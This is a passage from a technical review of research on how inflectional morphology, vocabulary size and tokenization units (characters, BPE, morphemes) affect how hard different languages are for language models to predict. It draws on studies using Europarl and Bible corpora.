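Suppose that, given the preceding text, a model assigns a probability of 1/64 to "book" in any form, and a probability of 1/4 to the plural once the noun is known. Encoding "books" then takes 6 + 2 = 8 bits. If k endings are equally likely, the ending takes log₂ k bits, which is one bit for two endings and about 3.6 bits for twelve. Context usually narrows the choice, so the average is lower in practice.

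More endings don't necessarily mean more bits in total, because an ending often expresses what another language puts in a separate word. The Finnish word *kirjoissani* means "in my books", and an English model also needs bits to predict "in" and "my". Cotterell and colleagues list 0.75 million English words and 0.52 million Finnish words for the same speeches, although the two texts have almost the same number of characters. Inflection makes the whole text harder to predict only if the endings take more bits than the words they replace, or if they express something that English leaves out.

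### Counting inflections in 21 languages

Cotterell and colleagues measured how much inflection each language has by its counting complexity, the number of inflectional categories it distinguishes. They took the counts from UniMorph, a collection of lexicons that list word forms with their grammatical features. English has six categories, including the third-person singular present ("talks"). Danish has 15, German 38, Portuguese 77, Polish 112 and Finnish 198, the most of the 21 languages they compared.

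They randomly assigned about 80% of the speeches to training and split the rest between tuning and testing. They trained two open-vocabulary models for each language. The simpler one, an n-gram model, looks back at most six units. It treats a word as one unit if the word occurs at least twice in the training text, and spells out all other words letter by letter. The other is an LSTM that predicts one character at a time.

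The LSTM did better than the n-gram model in all 21 languages, but even though it predicted characters, it still tended to need more bits for languages with more inflectional categories. Spearman's rank correlation between counting complexity and bits per English character was 0.59 (p < 0.005). Switching from the n-gram model to the LSTM reduced bits per English character from 1.10 to 0.85 for English but only from 1.18 to 1.05 for Finnish, so Finnish went from 7% harder than English to 24% harder.

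The number of inflectional categories only loosely tracks difficulty, though. German was the third hardest language for the LSTM despite having only 38 categories, and Slovenian, with 100, was as easy to predict as Greek, with 50.

Part of the looseness in the relationship may come from the count itself, which Cotterell and colleagues call crude. Czech has 195 categories and Slovak has 40, although speakers of the two languages usually understand each other. The difference probably comes from the lexicons rather than the languages. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* proposes a measure that needs no lexicon, the average number of different subwords that follow a given subword within a word. On Europarl, this number is 2.12 for English, 4.58 for Czech, 4.70 for Slovak and 7.14 for Finnish. Czech and Slovak get similar values, as expected, but the measure depends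 on the tokenizer.

Counting categories also fails to capture how predictable the forms are. Sagot (2013), in *Comparing Complexity Measures*, the talk that Cotterell and colleagues cite for counting complexity, covers entropy-based measures too, which account for predictability. *On the Complexity and Typology of Inflectional Morphological Systems* (2018) compares the number of categories with the predictability of forms in 36 languages and finds a trade-off. A language can mark many distinctions, as Finnish and Turkish do, or have highly irregular forms, but no language in the sample combines the two extremes. A high count may therefore go with regular endings, which should be easier for a character model to learn.

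### Removing the endings

A correlation can't rule out that highly inflected languages have something else in common that makes them hard to predict. Cotterell and colleagues therefore tried removing the inflection. They used a program called UDPipe to replace every word in the speeches with its lemma, or dictionary form, which turns "two cats were sitting" into "two cat be sit". They then trained new models on the lemmatized text and again divided the bits by the number of characters in the original English.

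The correlation with counting complexity disappeared. For the LSTM, it fell from 0.59 to −0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. The standard deviation among the languages also fell, from 0.065 to 0.039 bits. The table gives the LSTM's bits per English character for eight of the languages.

| Language | Inflectional categories | Full text | Lemmatized text | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
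| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Dutch | 26 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| French | 30 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Hungarian | 94 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Lithuanian | 152 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Czech | 195 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

Finnish changed the most, from needing 24% more bits than English in full text to 5% fewer after lemmatization. Lemmatization saved about two bits per Finnish word and a tenth of a bit per English word. Cotterell and colleagues took this as strong evidence that inflection was the main reason for the gap between the two languages. They also suggested that the saving may be a better measure of a language's inflection than its number of inflectional categories.

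The savings don't follow the number of categories closely. French saved as much as Czech with less than a sixth as many categories, and Lithuanian saved little with 152. Uneven lemmatization may be one reason, since UDPipe makes mistakes and any ending it leaves in place still adds bits.

Much of the difference between languages also remained after lemmatization. The standard deviation across languages fell from 0.065 to 0.039, but lemmatized texts needed about 11% fewer bits on average, which alone would have reduced it to 0.058. Only the rest of the drop reflects languages becoming more alike in difficulty. Dutch and German became the hardest languages. Both write compounds as single words, which lemmatization does not split, and Cotterell and colleagues mention compounding as a possible reason for the n-gram model's poor results on Dutch. But Finnish and Swedish also write compounds as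 single words, and their lemmatized texts were no harder to predict than the lemmatized English text.

### What else lemmatization removes

Lemmatization removes content along with endings, and it removes more from some languages than from others. The English phrase "in my books" becomes "in my book", which loses only the plural. The Finnish *kirjoissani* becomes *kirja*, "book", which also loses "in" and "my". The lemmatized texts are no longer parallel, because the Finnish one contains less information. It should need fewer bits than the English text for this reason alone, so the reversal between the two languages is weaker evidence than it looks.

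In some languages, lemmatization even removes the information about who did what to whom. In Latin, *canis hominem mordet* means "the dog bites the man" and *canem homo mordet* means "the man bites the dog". Lemmatized, both become *canis homo mordeo*. In English, word order would still distinguish the two meanings.

There is a further problem even within one language. UDPipe computes the lemmas from the full text, so anyone who has the full text also has the lemmas. The entropy of the full text, the number of bits a perfect model would need, therefore has two parts:

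H(full text) = H(lemmas) + H(endings | lemmas)

The second part is the uncertainty about the endings that remains once all the lemmas are known. Unless this uncertainty is zero, even a perfect model uses fewer bits when the endings are removed. Lemmatization therefore shows that the extra bits come from the endings, but not whether a better model could have predicted those endings.

Vylomova, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *Contextualization of Morphological Inflection*, studied something close to the second part of the formula. They gave a model sentences with some words replaced by their lemmas, and it had to restore the inflected forms. Their system first predicts each word's grammatical features, such as plural or past tense, and then spells out the form. It restored 90.4% of the forms in English, 74.8% in Polish and 59.3% in Finnish. When the researchers supplied the correct features,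 accuracy in Finnish rose to 86.5%, so most of the Finnish errors came from choosing the wrong features rather than misspelling the form.

Some features were much easier to infer than others. The system could usually infer an adjective's number, gender and case from its noun, so a good model should need few bits for such agreement endings. Most of the uncertainty came from features like noun number and verb tense, which depend on what the speaker means. In "two cats were sitting", "two" shows that the noun is plural, but nothing in the sentence rules out "are" instead of "were". The bits needed for these features encode real information, but English marks number and tense too, so they don't explain why a Finnish text should need more bits than its English translation.

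The system predicted common case endings, such as the nominative and accusative, better than rarer ones such as the instrumental, especially in languages with fixed word order. When the sentence contained only lemmas, accuracy dropped substantially in Polish and Latin, where case endings show the role of each noun. The accuracy figures are only a rough guide to the difficulty of language modeling, because the texts were not parallel and the system, unlike a language model, could use the words on both sides of the gap.

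Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Better Character Language Modeling Through Morphology*, found more direct evidence that character models miss predictable endings. They trained LSTMs to predict both text and, at the first letter of each annotated word, the word's grammatical features. At the "c" of "cats", for example, the model had to predict that the noun is plural. The extra training lowered bits per character in all 24 languages tested. Each comparison used the same test text, so the ordinary model must have been using more bits than necessary. On average, the gain was 31% larger for inflected words than for uninflected ones. The gains in Czech and Russian grew when the amount of training text doubled, so more text was not a substitute for training on grammatical features.

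But the languages with the most inflection did not benefit most. On Wikipedia text, English improved from 1.49 to 1.26 bits per character, while Finnish improved only from 1.70 to 1.67. In a second set of experiments, across all 24 languages, the gain correlated only weakly with the share of inflected words (0.15) but strongly with the amount of training data (0.93). Blevins and Zettlemoyer showed that character models use more bits than necessary on inflection, but their results don't explain why some languages take more bits to predict than others.

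### Four types of language on Wikipedia

*On the Relation between Linguistic Typology and (Limitations of) Multilingual Language Modeling* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2018) tested 50 languages, a much wider range than Europarl offers, including Amharic, Burmese, Korean and Tamil. It used 40,000 Wikipedia sentences in each language, 34,000 of them for training. The texts are comparable because they all come from Wikipedia, but they are not parallel.

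Gerz and colleagues' models predict whole words from a vocabulary of every word in the training text, however rare, so only words that first appear in the test text count as unknown. Including rare words greatly affects perplexity in highly inflected languages. Gerz and colleagues cite an earlier model whose perplexity on Finnish was about 20 with a vocabulary of the 5,000 most common words and about 2,000 with the full vocabulary.

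They sorted the languages into isolating, fusional, agglutinative and introflexive types. In introflexive languages, which include Amharic, Arabic and Hebrew, inflection changes the inside of a word. Hebrew, for example, inserts vowels between the consonants *š-m-r* to make forms of the verb "guard". The table gives averages for each type, with perplexities from the best of the three models they tested.

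| Type | "I will guard" | Type-token ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating | *tôi sẽ bảo vệ* (Vietnamese) | 0.05 | 326 |
| Fusional | *sorveglierò* (Italian) | 0.11 | 618 |
| Introflexive | *'ešmor* (Hebrew) | 0.14 | 1,386 |
| Agglutinative | *koruyacağım* (Turkish) | 0.16 | 1,727 |

The type of language accounted for 37% of the variance in perplexity. The best predictor was the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the number of running words. Its correlation with perplexity was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the number of distinct words alone. Gerz and colleagues preferred the ratio because the number of distinct words also depends on the articles' topics. They concluded that some languages are inherently harder for established statistical models.

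They also warned that perplexities are not directly comparable across languages. Differences in word count can have a very large effect. Their best perplexity for English was 371, which is 8.5 bits per word. Suppose that Finnish needed the same total number of bits as English for the same content. Finnish uses about 30% fewer words in Europarl, so it would need 12.3 bits per word, and its perplexity would be about 5,000. The measured perplexity was 2,236. This estimate is rough because the articles differ and the Finnish test text has more than twice as many unknown words as the English one. But it shows that the sixfold gap between English and Finnish could arise even if both languages needed the same total number of bits.

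The same problem affects the correlation with the type-token ratio. When a language expresses more in each word, its texts contain fewer words in total but more distinct ones, which raises the ratio. Each word also carries more information, which raises the perplexity. Japanese shows how much the results depend on where words are divided. It is agglutinative, but its perplexity was 136, lower than the 158 for Vietnamese. Japanese is written without spaces, so software has to divide it into words, and it usually separates particles and many verb endings from the words they follow.

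Comparisons between models of the same language avoid this problem. Gerz and colleagues trained two LSTMs, one that treated each word as an indivisible unit and one that built its representation of each input word from the word's letters. Using the letters lowered perplexity from 494 to 371 in English and from 4,263 to 2,236 in Finnish, a reduction of 0.4 bits per word in English and 0.9 in Finnish. This would be expected if rarity is part of the problem, since a model can use the letters to recognize two rare forms of the same word as related.

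### The correlation that did not return

In 2019, Mielke and the three other researchers from the original Europarl study revisited the question with a fifth colleague. They kept the same 21 languages and category counts but trained better-tuned LSTMs, one on characters and one on BPE units. They also used the corrected edition of Europarl and replaced bits per English character with difficulty coefficients.

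This time they found almost no correlation between counting complexity and difficulty. Spearman's coefficient was 0.091 for the BPE models and 0.110 for the character models, and neither was close to significance (p > 0.6). Finnish had become much easier to predict and was no longer an outlier. An arithmetic error in the first study can't explain the change, because the original surprisals still gave the original correlation. In their terms, they could replicate the result from the original data but could not reproduce it under new conditions.

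Mielke and colleagues suspected that outliers such as Finnish had produced most of the original correlation, and concluded that counting complexity is not a good predictor of difficulty. Finnish alone can't explain the change, because a rank correlation limits the influence of any single extreme value, and leaving Finnish out of the rounded 2018 figures lowers the correlation only from 0.58 to 0.53. Other languages must have moved in the difficulty ranking too. For example, Lithuanian, which has 152 categories, went from the middle of the ranking to being one of the easiest languages.

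The improvement on Finnish suggests that the first models used more bits than necessary to predict the language. But the researchers changed the data and the measure at the same time as the models, so the models may not account for all of the improvement. They also did not repeat the lemmatization test, which would have shown whether endings still added two bits per Finnish word with the better models.

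Two other measures of grammar predicted difficulty no better. One estimates how well a word predicts the part of speech of the word it depends on, as an adjective predicts a noun. Its average correlated with difficulty at 0.004 for BPE models and −0.045 for character models on Europarl. The other is whether a language inflects mainly with prefixes or suffixes. This made no significant difference on the Bibles, although only one language in that comparison was strongly prefixing. Shani and colleagues now describe morphology as an interaction effect, meaning that the same feature can seem harmful with one tokenizer or amount of training data and largely harmless with another.

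Mielke and colleagues thought that counting complexity might still predict difficulty in a larger sample. On Europarl, it had a rank correlation of 0.666 with word inventory, the number of distinct words in the training text, and word inventory predicted difficulty for BPE models on the Bibles. They couldn't check because they had no category counts for many of the Bible languages.

The argument is suggestive at best, because two measures can have zero correlation with each other even if each has a correlation of 0.7 with a third. Still, the overlap between inflection and word inventory does seem to be general. *A Comparison Between Morphological Complexity Measures* covers more than 500 languages and reports strong correlations between expert descriptions of their morphology and measures calculated from texts. Park and colleagues go further and treat the number of distinct words as an approximate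 measure of morphology. If that is right, a correlation between word inventory and difficulty would be evidence for the original claim.

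## The number of distinct words as the cause

Mielke and colleagues found no link between difficulty and inflectional categories, so they tried a cruder measure, the word inventory. This is the number of distinct word forms, or types. "Book" and "books" are two types, however often each occurs. Word inventory predicted difficulty better than any other feature they tested.

The table shows how the number of distinct words correlates with the difficulty coefficient d. Pearson's coefficient, unlike Spearman's, measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

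| Texts | Units the model predicts | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibles, 62 languages | BPE | 0.742 | 0.751 |
| Bibles, 62 languages | characters | 0.034 | −0.025 |
| Europarl, 21 languages | BPE | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Europarl, 21 languages | characters | 0.107 | 0.008 |

For BPE models on the Bibles, word inventory accounts for about 55% of the variance in difficulty (0.742² = 0.55). Mielke and colleagues ran 28 tests, enough for one or two to look significant by chance, so they accepted only p-values below about 0.009. The p-value for this correlation was below 10⁻¹¹. The other correlations in the table are close to zero. An explanation therefore has to account for why a large inventory goes with difficulty for BPE models but not for character models, and on the Bibles but not on the parliamentary text.

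### Too few examples of each unit

Mielke and colleagues suggest that the Bibles are too short to train a model on all the units that a language with a large inventory needs. A neural model stores a list of numbers for every unit in its tokenizer vocabulary. These numbers start out random, and training improves them mainly when the unit appears in the text. A unit that appears only a few times is undertrained, which means that its numbers stay poor and the model is bad at predicting both the unit and whatever comes after it.

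The table compares two invented languages, A and B, to show the size of the problem. Each has a training text of 480,000 running words, about what remains of a 700,000-word Bible after a third is set aside for tuning and testing. The table follows Mielke and colleagues in setting the number of BPE merges at 0.4 times the number of distinct words (types).

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
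| Running words | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Types | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.025 | 0.104 |
| Average occurrences per type | 40 | 9.6 |
| BPE merges | 4,800 | 20,000 |
| Average occurrences per BPE unit | about 100 or more | about 24 or more |

If the model stores 400 numbers for each unit, it has to learn about 1.9 million numbers for language A and 8 million for language B, from the same amount of text. In both languages, most types occur much less often than the average, because a few words such as "and" make up a large share of any text.

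A character model does not have this problem, because it has perhaps a hundred units in either language. A Bible contains millions of characters, so all but the rarest letters occur thousands of times. This would explain why the number of distinct words does not predict difficulty for character models.

The type-token ratio predicted difficulty about as well on the Bibles. This is unsurprising, since the ratio is 1 divided by the average number of occurrences per type (1/40 = 0.025 for language A), and Mielke and colleagues note that a high ratio is a traditional warning sign of undertraining. They also tried the entropy of the word frequencies, which also reflects how often each form occurs. Entropy correlated with the word inventory and predicted difficulty no better.

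### What should happen with more text

If undertraining is the cause, the correlation should weaken as the training text grows. The English side of Europarl has 6.4 million words, about nine times as many as a Bible. Under Heaps' law, nine times as much text contains a little over three times as many types, so the average number of occurrences per type would almost triple, from 40 to about 110 in language A and from 9.6 to about 26 in language B. Language B would still have about a quarter as many examples per type as language A, but the difference should matter less because a model learns less from the hundredth example of a word than from the tenth.

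The missing correlation on Europarl fits this prediction, but besides differing in length from the Bibles, Europarl covers a narrower range of languages, which may also explain the result. The Bible sample runs from Vietnamese and Māori, whose words hardly change form, to Xhosa and several Quechuan languages, which build very long words. Europarl has neither extreme, and a correlation usually shrinks when a sample leaves out the extremes. Mielke and colleagues point out that 21 languages also give a test little power, but low power alone is probably not the reason, since a measured correlation of 0.04 among 21 languages has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.46, well below 0.74.

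A cleaner test would be to train models of the same languages on short and long versions of the same corpus. Mielke and colleagues came close when they cut Europarl to about a million words to compare original with translated text. But they did this for only ten languages and reported only the difference between the two kinds of text.

A study with more training text seems at first to contradict the prediction. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) asked why scrambling word order hurts models of some languages more than others. They trained small transformers on 650,000 Europarl sentences in each of ten languages, using both the original sentences and versions shuffled to different degrees. They then tried to predict each model's surprisal from simple statistics of the text, including the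 number of types, average word length, average sentence length and the share of the text made up of the 100 most frequent words. They fitted the formula on nine languages and tested it on the tenth. For a given degree of shuffling, the statistics explained on average 79% of the variance between languages.

However, Mayer Martins and colleagues measured average surprisal per token, which depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits a sentence into. That number is also one of their predictors, so part of the fit may come from how they calculated surprisal. Their result does not show that a language with many types needs more bits for the same content. They suggest a possible cause of the differences that is close to undertraining, which is that small models may lack the capacity for languages that rely on rare subwords and may learn those subwords slowly.

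Shani and colleagues likewise attribute the predictive power of vocabulary size mainly to sparse data and how tokenizers split words, rather than to any inherent complexity of the vocabulary.

### Whether the tokenizer setting creates the correlation

If language B has four times as many distinct words as language A, setting the number of merges at 0.4 times the number of distinct words gives B a tokenizer vocabulary about four times as large. If large vocabularies are bad for a model trained on a short text, the correlation between the number of distinct words and difficulty could be a side effect of this rule.

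Mielke and colleagues chose 0.4 because it gave the lowest surprisal on Europarl's tuning data, averaged over the 21 languages. The best value for each language ranged from 0.2 for Estonian and 0.3 for Finnish to 0.8 for English and 0.9 for Italian and Portuguese. A shared value of 0.4 therefore gives Finnish more units than is best for it, and English fewer. If the same is true of the Bibles, the rule puts languages with many types at a disadvantage.

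When Mielke and colleagues tuned the number of merges separately for each language, the Europarl difficulties hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because Europarl had shown no correlation between types and difficulty to begin with. Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained the same kind of LSTM on Bibles in 92 languages, also setting the number of merges to 0.4 times the number of types, and found a rank correlation of 0.80 between types and surprisal for BPE models. They then used the same number of merges for every language, trying several values, and report nearly identical results.

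With a fixed number of merges, languages A and B would have equally large tokenizer vocabularies, so the rule probably didn't create the correlation. But the evidence is thin, because it consists of one footnote that gives neither the numbers of merges nor the resulting correlations. The correlation must also fade as the number of merges approaches zero, since a character model is in effect a BPE model with no merges, and for character models the correlation is weak or absent. Measuring it at a series of fixed sizes, from a few hundred merges upward, would show where it begins.

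A fixed number might not help language B much. Its rare words would break into more pieces, and the model would still have few examples of those pieces in the right combination, even though each piece would be common enough to learn.

### Vocabulary or morphology

Mielke and colleagues present the number of distinct words (types) as a simple statistic of the text, and contrast it with the linguistic features that failed to predict difficulty. Park and colleagues confirmed that this number is the best predictor for BPE models. But they read it as a measure of morphology, so they reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that morphology makes languages harder to model.

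They rely on two earlier studies. Kimmo Kettunen showed in 2014 that the type-token ratio and average word length give the same overall ranking of languages as more elaborate measures of morphological complexity. In *A Comparison Between Morphological Complexity Measures*, Bentz and colleagues argue that text-based and expert measures correlate strongly enough for researchers to use them interchangeably. Consistent with this, Gerz and colleagues found that type-token ratios are low in isolating languages and high in agglutinative ones.

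The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer and common words repeat, so comparing texts of different lengths would make the shorter one look richer in forms. *What do complexity measures measure?* (2022), a comparison of eight such measures, describes the usual remedy of calculating the ratio in windows of a fixed size. Park and colleagues include a version of this, the moving-average type-token ratio, which averages the ratios from a 500-word window as it slides through the text.

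Differences in the number of distinct words are stronger evidence of differences in morphology when the texts are translations of each other. *Comparing morphological complexity of Spanish, Otomi and Nahuatl* (2018) argues that translations express more or less the same meanings and functions, so their type-token ratios can be compared directly. If two Bibles mention the same people, animals and events, but one has four times as many distinct words, the difference must come largely from how the language forms and writes its words.

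Other things besides inflection also increase the number of distinct words. German adds them by writing compounds without spaces, and a translator who uses many synonyms adds them in any language. On Europarl, the number of inflectional categories accounts for only about 48% of the variance in the number of distinct words.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, shows how much the number of distinct words can vary within one language. Kunz trained small transformers on web text that a language model had translated into English from 24 languages, with 100 megabytes from each. The text from Kinyarwanda contained about 351,000 distinct words, and the text from Javanese about 611,000. The web pages differed in content between languages, so translations of the same content would presumably vary less.

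In Kunz's experiment, models trained on text with a larger variety of words tended to predict better. All the models used the same tokenizer and the same English test texts, so their perplexities are comparable. A higher type-token ratio in the training text was associated with lower perplexity on passages from textbooks, travel guides and news (a correlation of −0.56). With a gigabyte of training text, the correlation was 0.06. The quality of the translations predicted perplexity much better than the ratio did, so variety may not have been the cause. Still, the result suggests that a varied vocabulary is not harmful in itself. If having more distinct words does make a language harder to predict, the likelier reason is that the same content is spread over more forms.

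To separate the two views, one could split the number of types into two factors:

types = lemmas × average number of forms per lemma

*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) measures inflection by the mean number of forms per lemma, which it calls mean size of paradigm. A text with 50,000 types might have 10,000 lemmas with five forms each, or 25,000 lemmas with two forms each. The first text should need more bits if inflection makes a language hard to predict, but the two should be equally hard if only the number of types matters. A regression on the number of lemmas and the number of forms per lemma could test this across many languages.

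Lemmas are hard to count because the count requires texts in which someone has marked the dictionary form of each word. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* includes precalculated values for 33 languages, about a third as many as Park and colleagues studied. Park and colleagues found that six of twelve expert-described features of morphology were associated with surprisal in BPE models. But they tested each feature separately, so their results don't show whether morphology explains anything beyond what the number of types explains.

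The two views may also describe different steps of one process. Inflection creates many word forms, so each form is rarer, and a model with too little text fails to learn them. Morphology would then be a real cause of difficulty, but its effect would weaken as the training text grows. Mayer Martins and colleagues propose a similar reconciliation, in which vocabulary statistics predict difficulty well because they capture a language's grammar in finer detail than labels such as "free word order" do.

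### What can follow each token

*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* criticizes the type-token ratio for a different reason. The ratio is calculated from words in isolation, while a language model predicts each word from the ones before it. A text consisting of the alphabet, written once, has 26 tokens and 26 types, so its ratio is 1, the highest possible value. Yet a model that has learned the alphabet can predict every letter after the first with certainty. If the alphabet is repeated a hundred times, the ratio falls to 0.01, although each letter is as predictable as before.

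The paper's alternative starts from the measure that gave Czech and Slovak similar values, the number of different tokens that follow a given token, and adds a second one for how evenly they are spread. Let f(t, t′) be the number of times that token t′ comes directly after token t. The accessor variety of t is the number of different tokens that ever follow it:

AV(t) = number of tokens t′ with f(t, t′) > 0

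In the recited alphabet, every letter has an accessor variety of 1. To measure evenness, one first turns the counts into probabilities by dividing them by N(t), the number of times that any token follows t:

p(t′ | t) = f(t, t′) / N(t)

The entropic efficiency of t is the entropy of these probabilities, divided by the highest entropy they could have:

η(t) = −Σ p(t′ | t) log₂ p(t′ | t) / log₂ M

The sum runs over all the tokens that follow t. M is the smaller of N(t) and the number of different tokens that could follow. An efficiency of 0 means the next token is always the same, and 1 means the possibilities are spread as evenly as they can be.

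For example, suppose a tokenizer has the unit "walk", and in a small corpus "ing" follows it four times, "ed" twice, and "er" and "s" once each. Four different units follow "walk", so its accessor variety is 4. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. With eight occurrences, the maximum entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the efficiency is 1.75 / 3 = 0.58. The entropy is also the lowest average surprisal a model can reach after "walk" if it sees only the current token, which is the paper's reason for expecting these measures to reflect the difficulty of prediction.

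The paper calculates both measures on about 211,000 parallel lines of Europarl and averages them over each language's tokenizer vocabulary. The table compares them with the moving-average type-token ratio of the same tokens.

| | English | German | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessor variety | 2.12 | 4.04 | 7.14 |
| Entropic efficiency | 0.159 | 0.263 | 0.368 |
| Moving-average type-token ratio | 0.318 | 0.358 | 0.457 |

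Accessor variety is more than three times as high in Finnish as in English, while the type-token ratio is only 44% higher. Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian, the three of the 21 languages that linguists usually class as agglutinative, have the highest values for both new measures.

The averages describe only what happens inside words. The software counts "ing" after "walk" but not the word after "walking", so the averages omit the choice of the next word, which accounts for many of a language model's bits. The software also leaves out units that nearly always stand alone as whole words, which removes 59% of the English tokenizer's vocabulary but only 29% of the Finnish tokenizer's.

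The paper sorts languages by the two measures but never tests the measures against a model's loss. It hypothesizes that a model has more trouble when each token has many almost equally likely successors. Testing this would require a measure of difficulty that is comparable across languages, and the paper rejects the existing ones.

Mielke and colleagues measured difficulty on Europarl with different models and tokenizers, so their results allow only a rough check. English has the lowest values for both measures and was among the easiest languages to predict, and Hungarian has high values and was among the hardest. But Lithuanian, with an accessor variety of 6.26 and an efficiency of 0.336, has much higher values than German on both measures, and it was one of the easiest languages while German was the hardest.

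Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025) later calculated the measures for seven languages in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*. Hebrew and Tamil had the same moving-average type-token ratio, 0.69, but accessor varieties of 27.5 and 41.5, so the measures can show a difference that the ratio does not. (The values are higher than those for Europarl because the texts and the method of counting differ.) This study does not directly test the hypothesis either, because it examines how models use the positions of tokens, and its models fill in gaps rather than predict the next token.

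Kunz compared the measures with perplexity, using the English texts translated from 24 languages. Accessor variety was mostly unrelated to perplexity. Higher efficiency in the training text went with lower perplexity on most of the test texts. For the models trained on a gigabyte, the correlation on one test text was −0.62. Under the hypothesis, one would expect the opposite sign, but the hypothesis is about the text that a model has to predict, and Kunz's models all had to predict the same English texts.

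## Characters, subwords or morphemes as the unit of prediction

In models trained on the same Bible translations, languages with many distinct words were hard for BPE models but not for character models. Some of the difficulty must therefore depend on the units a model predicts. Besides single characters and the frequent strings that BPE finds, researchers have tried units that match a language's morphemes.

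### What each unit costs

Predicting characters instead of words makes the sequence longer. In "The flights the airline was canceling were full", "flights" and "were" are separated by four words, or 27 characters counting spaces. A character model has to retain the information that "flights" is plural across all 27 characters, until the second letter of the verb, where "was" and "were" first differ. On the English side of Europarl, a word averages about six characters including the space, so a character model makes about six times as many predictions as a word model and needs about six times as much computation if the networks are the same size.

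A character model stores a list of numbers for each letter but none for a whole word such as "book", so it has to work out what b, o, o and k mean together every time the word occurs.

Large subwords reverse this trade-off. A BPE model that keeps the Turkish *kılıçla*, "with the sword", as one unit predicts it in one step instead of seven, but needs separate examples of that unit. If the word is split into its two morphemes, the model needs two steps, but both units also occur in other words. A person or program must first identify the boundary between them.

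### Characters and BPE rank languages differently

Most languages in the study by Mielke and colleagues changed difficulty rank depending on whether the model predicted characters or subwords, so a claim that Finnish is harder than French is incomplete without the unit of prediction. German was the hardest with both units, so neither long sequences nor rare units alone can explain its position.

The unit that makes difficulty more equal across languages also differs between the two corpora. The difficulty coefficients varied less with BPE on Europarl, but slightly less with characters on the Bibles. This may be because Europarl is much longer, which should make rare units less of a problem.

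The table lists the number of BPE merges that worked best for each Europarl language in the same study, as a fraction of the language's types.

| Best number of merges per type | Languages |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Estonian |
| 0.3 | Finnish, Lithuanian |
| 0.4 | German, Hungarian, Latvian, Slovak, Slovenian, Spanish |
| 0.5 | Danish, French, Polish, Swedish |
| 0.6 | Bulgarian |
| 0.7 | Greek |
| 0.8 | English |
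| 0.9 | Italian, Portuguese |

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding from the table that highly inflected languages need smaller pieces. First, the values are merges per type, and the number of types varies widely between languages. If Finnish has 2.7 times as many types as English, then 0.3 merges per type in Finnish and 0.8 in English give about the same number of merges. Second, Spanish is at 0.4 while Portuguese, a close relative with similar inflection, is at 0.9. This gap suggests that surprisal hardly changes over a wide range of settings, so which setting comes out best can be a matter of chance.

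This would also explain why tuning the number for each language barely changed the difficulty coefficients, while switching to characters reordered them.

### The length of a text in characters

Mielke and colleagues found that one property, the number of characters in the test text, predicted difficulty for character models on both corpora. The models needed more bits for languages that use more characters to express the same content. The Pearson correlation was 0.62 on Europarl. On the Bibles, the p-value was 0.000013, which for 62 languages corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

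Extra letters should add few bits if they are predictable. After "Puts" in the German *Putsch*, a good model will give the "c" and then the "h" a high probability. In the Europarl models that Cotterell and colleagues trained in 2018, Portuguese needed only 4% more bits than English, although it had 17% more characters. Still, every extra letter adds some bits, and it also pushes earlier words further back, which makes it harder for an LSTM to use them.

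Larger units should reduce both problems. On the Bibles, the correlation between length in characters and difficulty was practically zero for BPE models (p = 0.917), and Mielke and colleagues suggest that larger units effectively eliminate this source of difficulty. The Europarl results support this less, with a correlation of 0.51 for BPE models and 0.62 for character models. The BPE correlation missed their strict threshold for significance, but 21 languages are too few to distinguish it from the character correlation.

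Many letters are therefore a disadvantage with characters, as many word forms are with BPE.

### Five ways to split a Bible verse

Park and colleagues asked whether units closer to morphemes would avoid both problems. They took the Bibles that Mielke and colleagues had used, dropped the constructed languages Esperanto and Klingon, and added 41 more translations, for a total of 145 Bibles in 92 languages from 22 families. The additions include Greenlandic, Plains Cree, Central Alaskan Yup'ik and two varieties of Inuktitut, all of which can have extremely long words. Each Bible has 16,926 verses for training and 4,225 each for tuning and testing.

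Researchers have trained LSTMs on characters, on BPE units and on the output of Morfessor, a program that looks for morphemes without using grammatical rules. Morfessor searches for a short list of word pieces that also allows a compact encoding of the text. Suppose a text contains 50 noun stems, each with the same ten endings. A list of whole words needs 500 entries, while a list of stems and endings needs only 60, but every noun in the text then takes two units instead of one. Morfessor splits the nouns if the shorter list saves more space than the extra units take up.

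For seven languages, Park and colleagues could also split words with finite-state transducers, which are programs in which linguists had encoded a language's stems, endings and sound changes. The Turkish one analyzes *kılıçla* as the noun *kılıç* in the instrumental case. Park and colleagues altered such programs to return the word itself with its morpheme boundaries marked, and when a program produced several splits, they generally took the one with the fewest pieces. They used BPE or Morfessor for words that the rules did not cover, such as many names, which made five methods in all.

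The table shows how they split a verse from Acts, "he killed James the brother of John with the sword". Hyphens mark the splits within words, and the count includes the final period.

| Method | The verse in Turkish | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | every letter and space separately | 42 |
| BPE | Yuhan-nanın kardeşi Yakubu kılıçla öldürdü | 7 |
| Morfessor | Yuhanna-nın kardeş-i Yakub-u kılıç-la öldürdü | 10 |
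| Rules, then BPE | Yuhan-nanın kardeş-i Yakub-u kılıç-la öl-dür-dü | 12 |
| Rules, then Morfessor | Yuhanna-nın kardeş-i Yakub-u kılıç-la öl-dür-dü | 12 |

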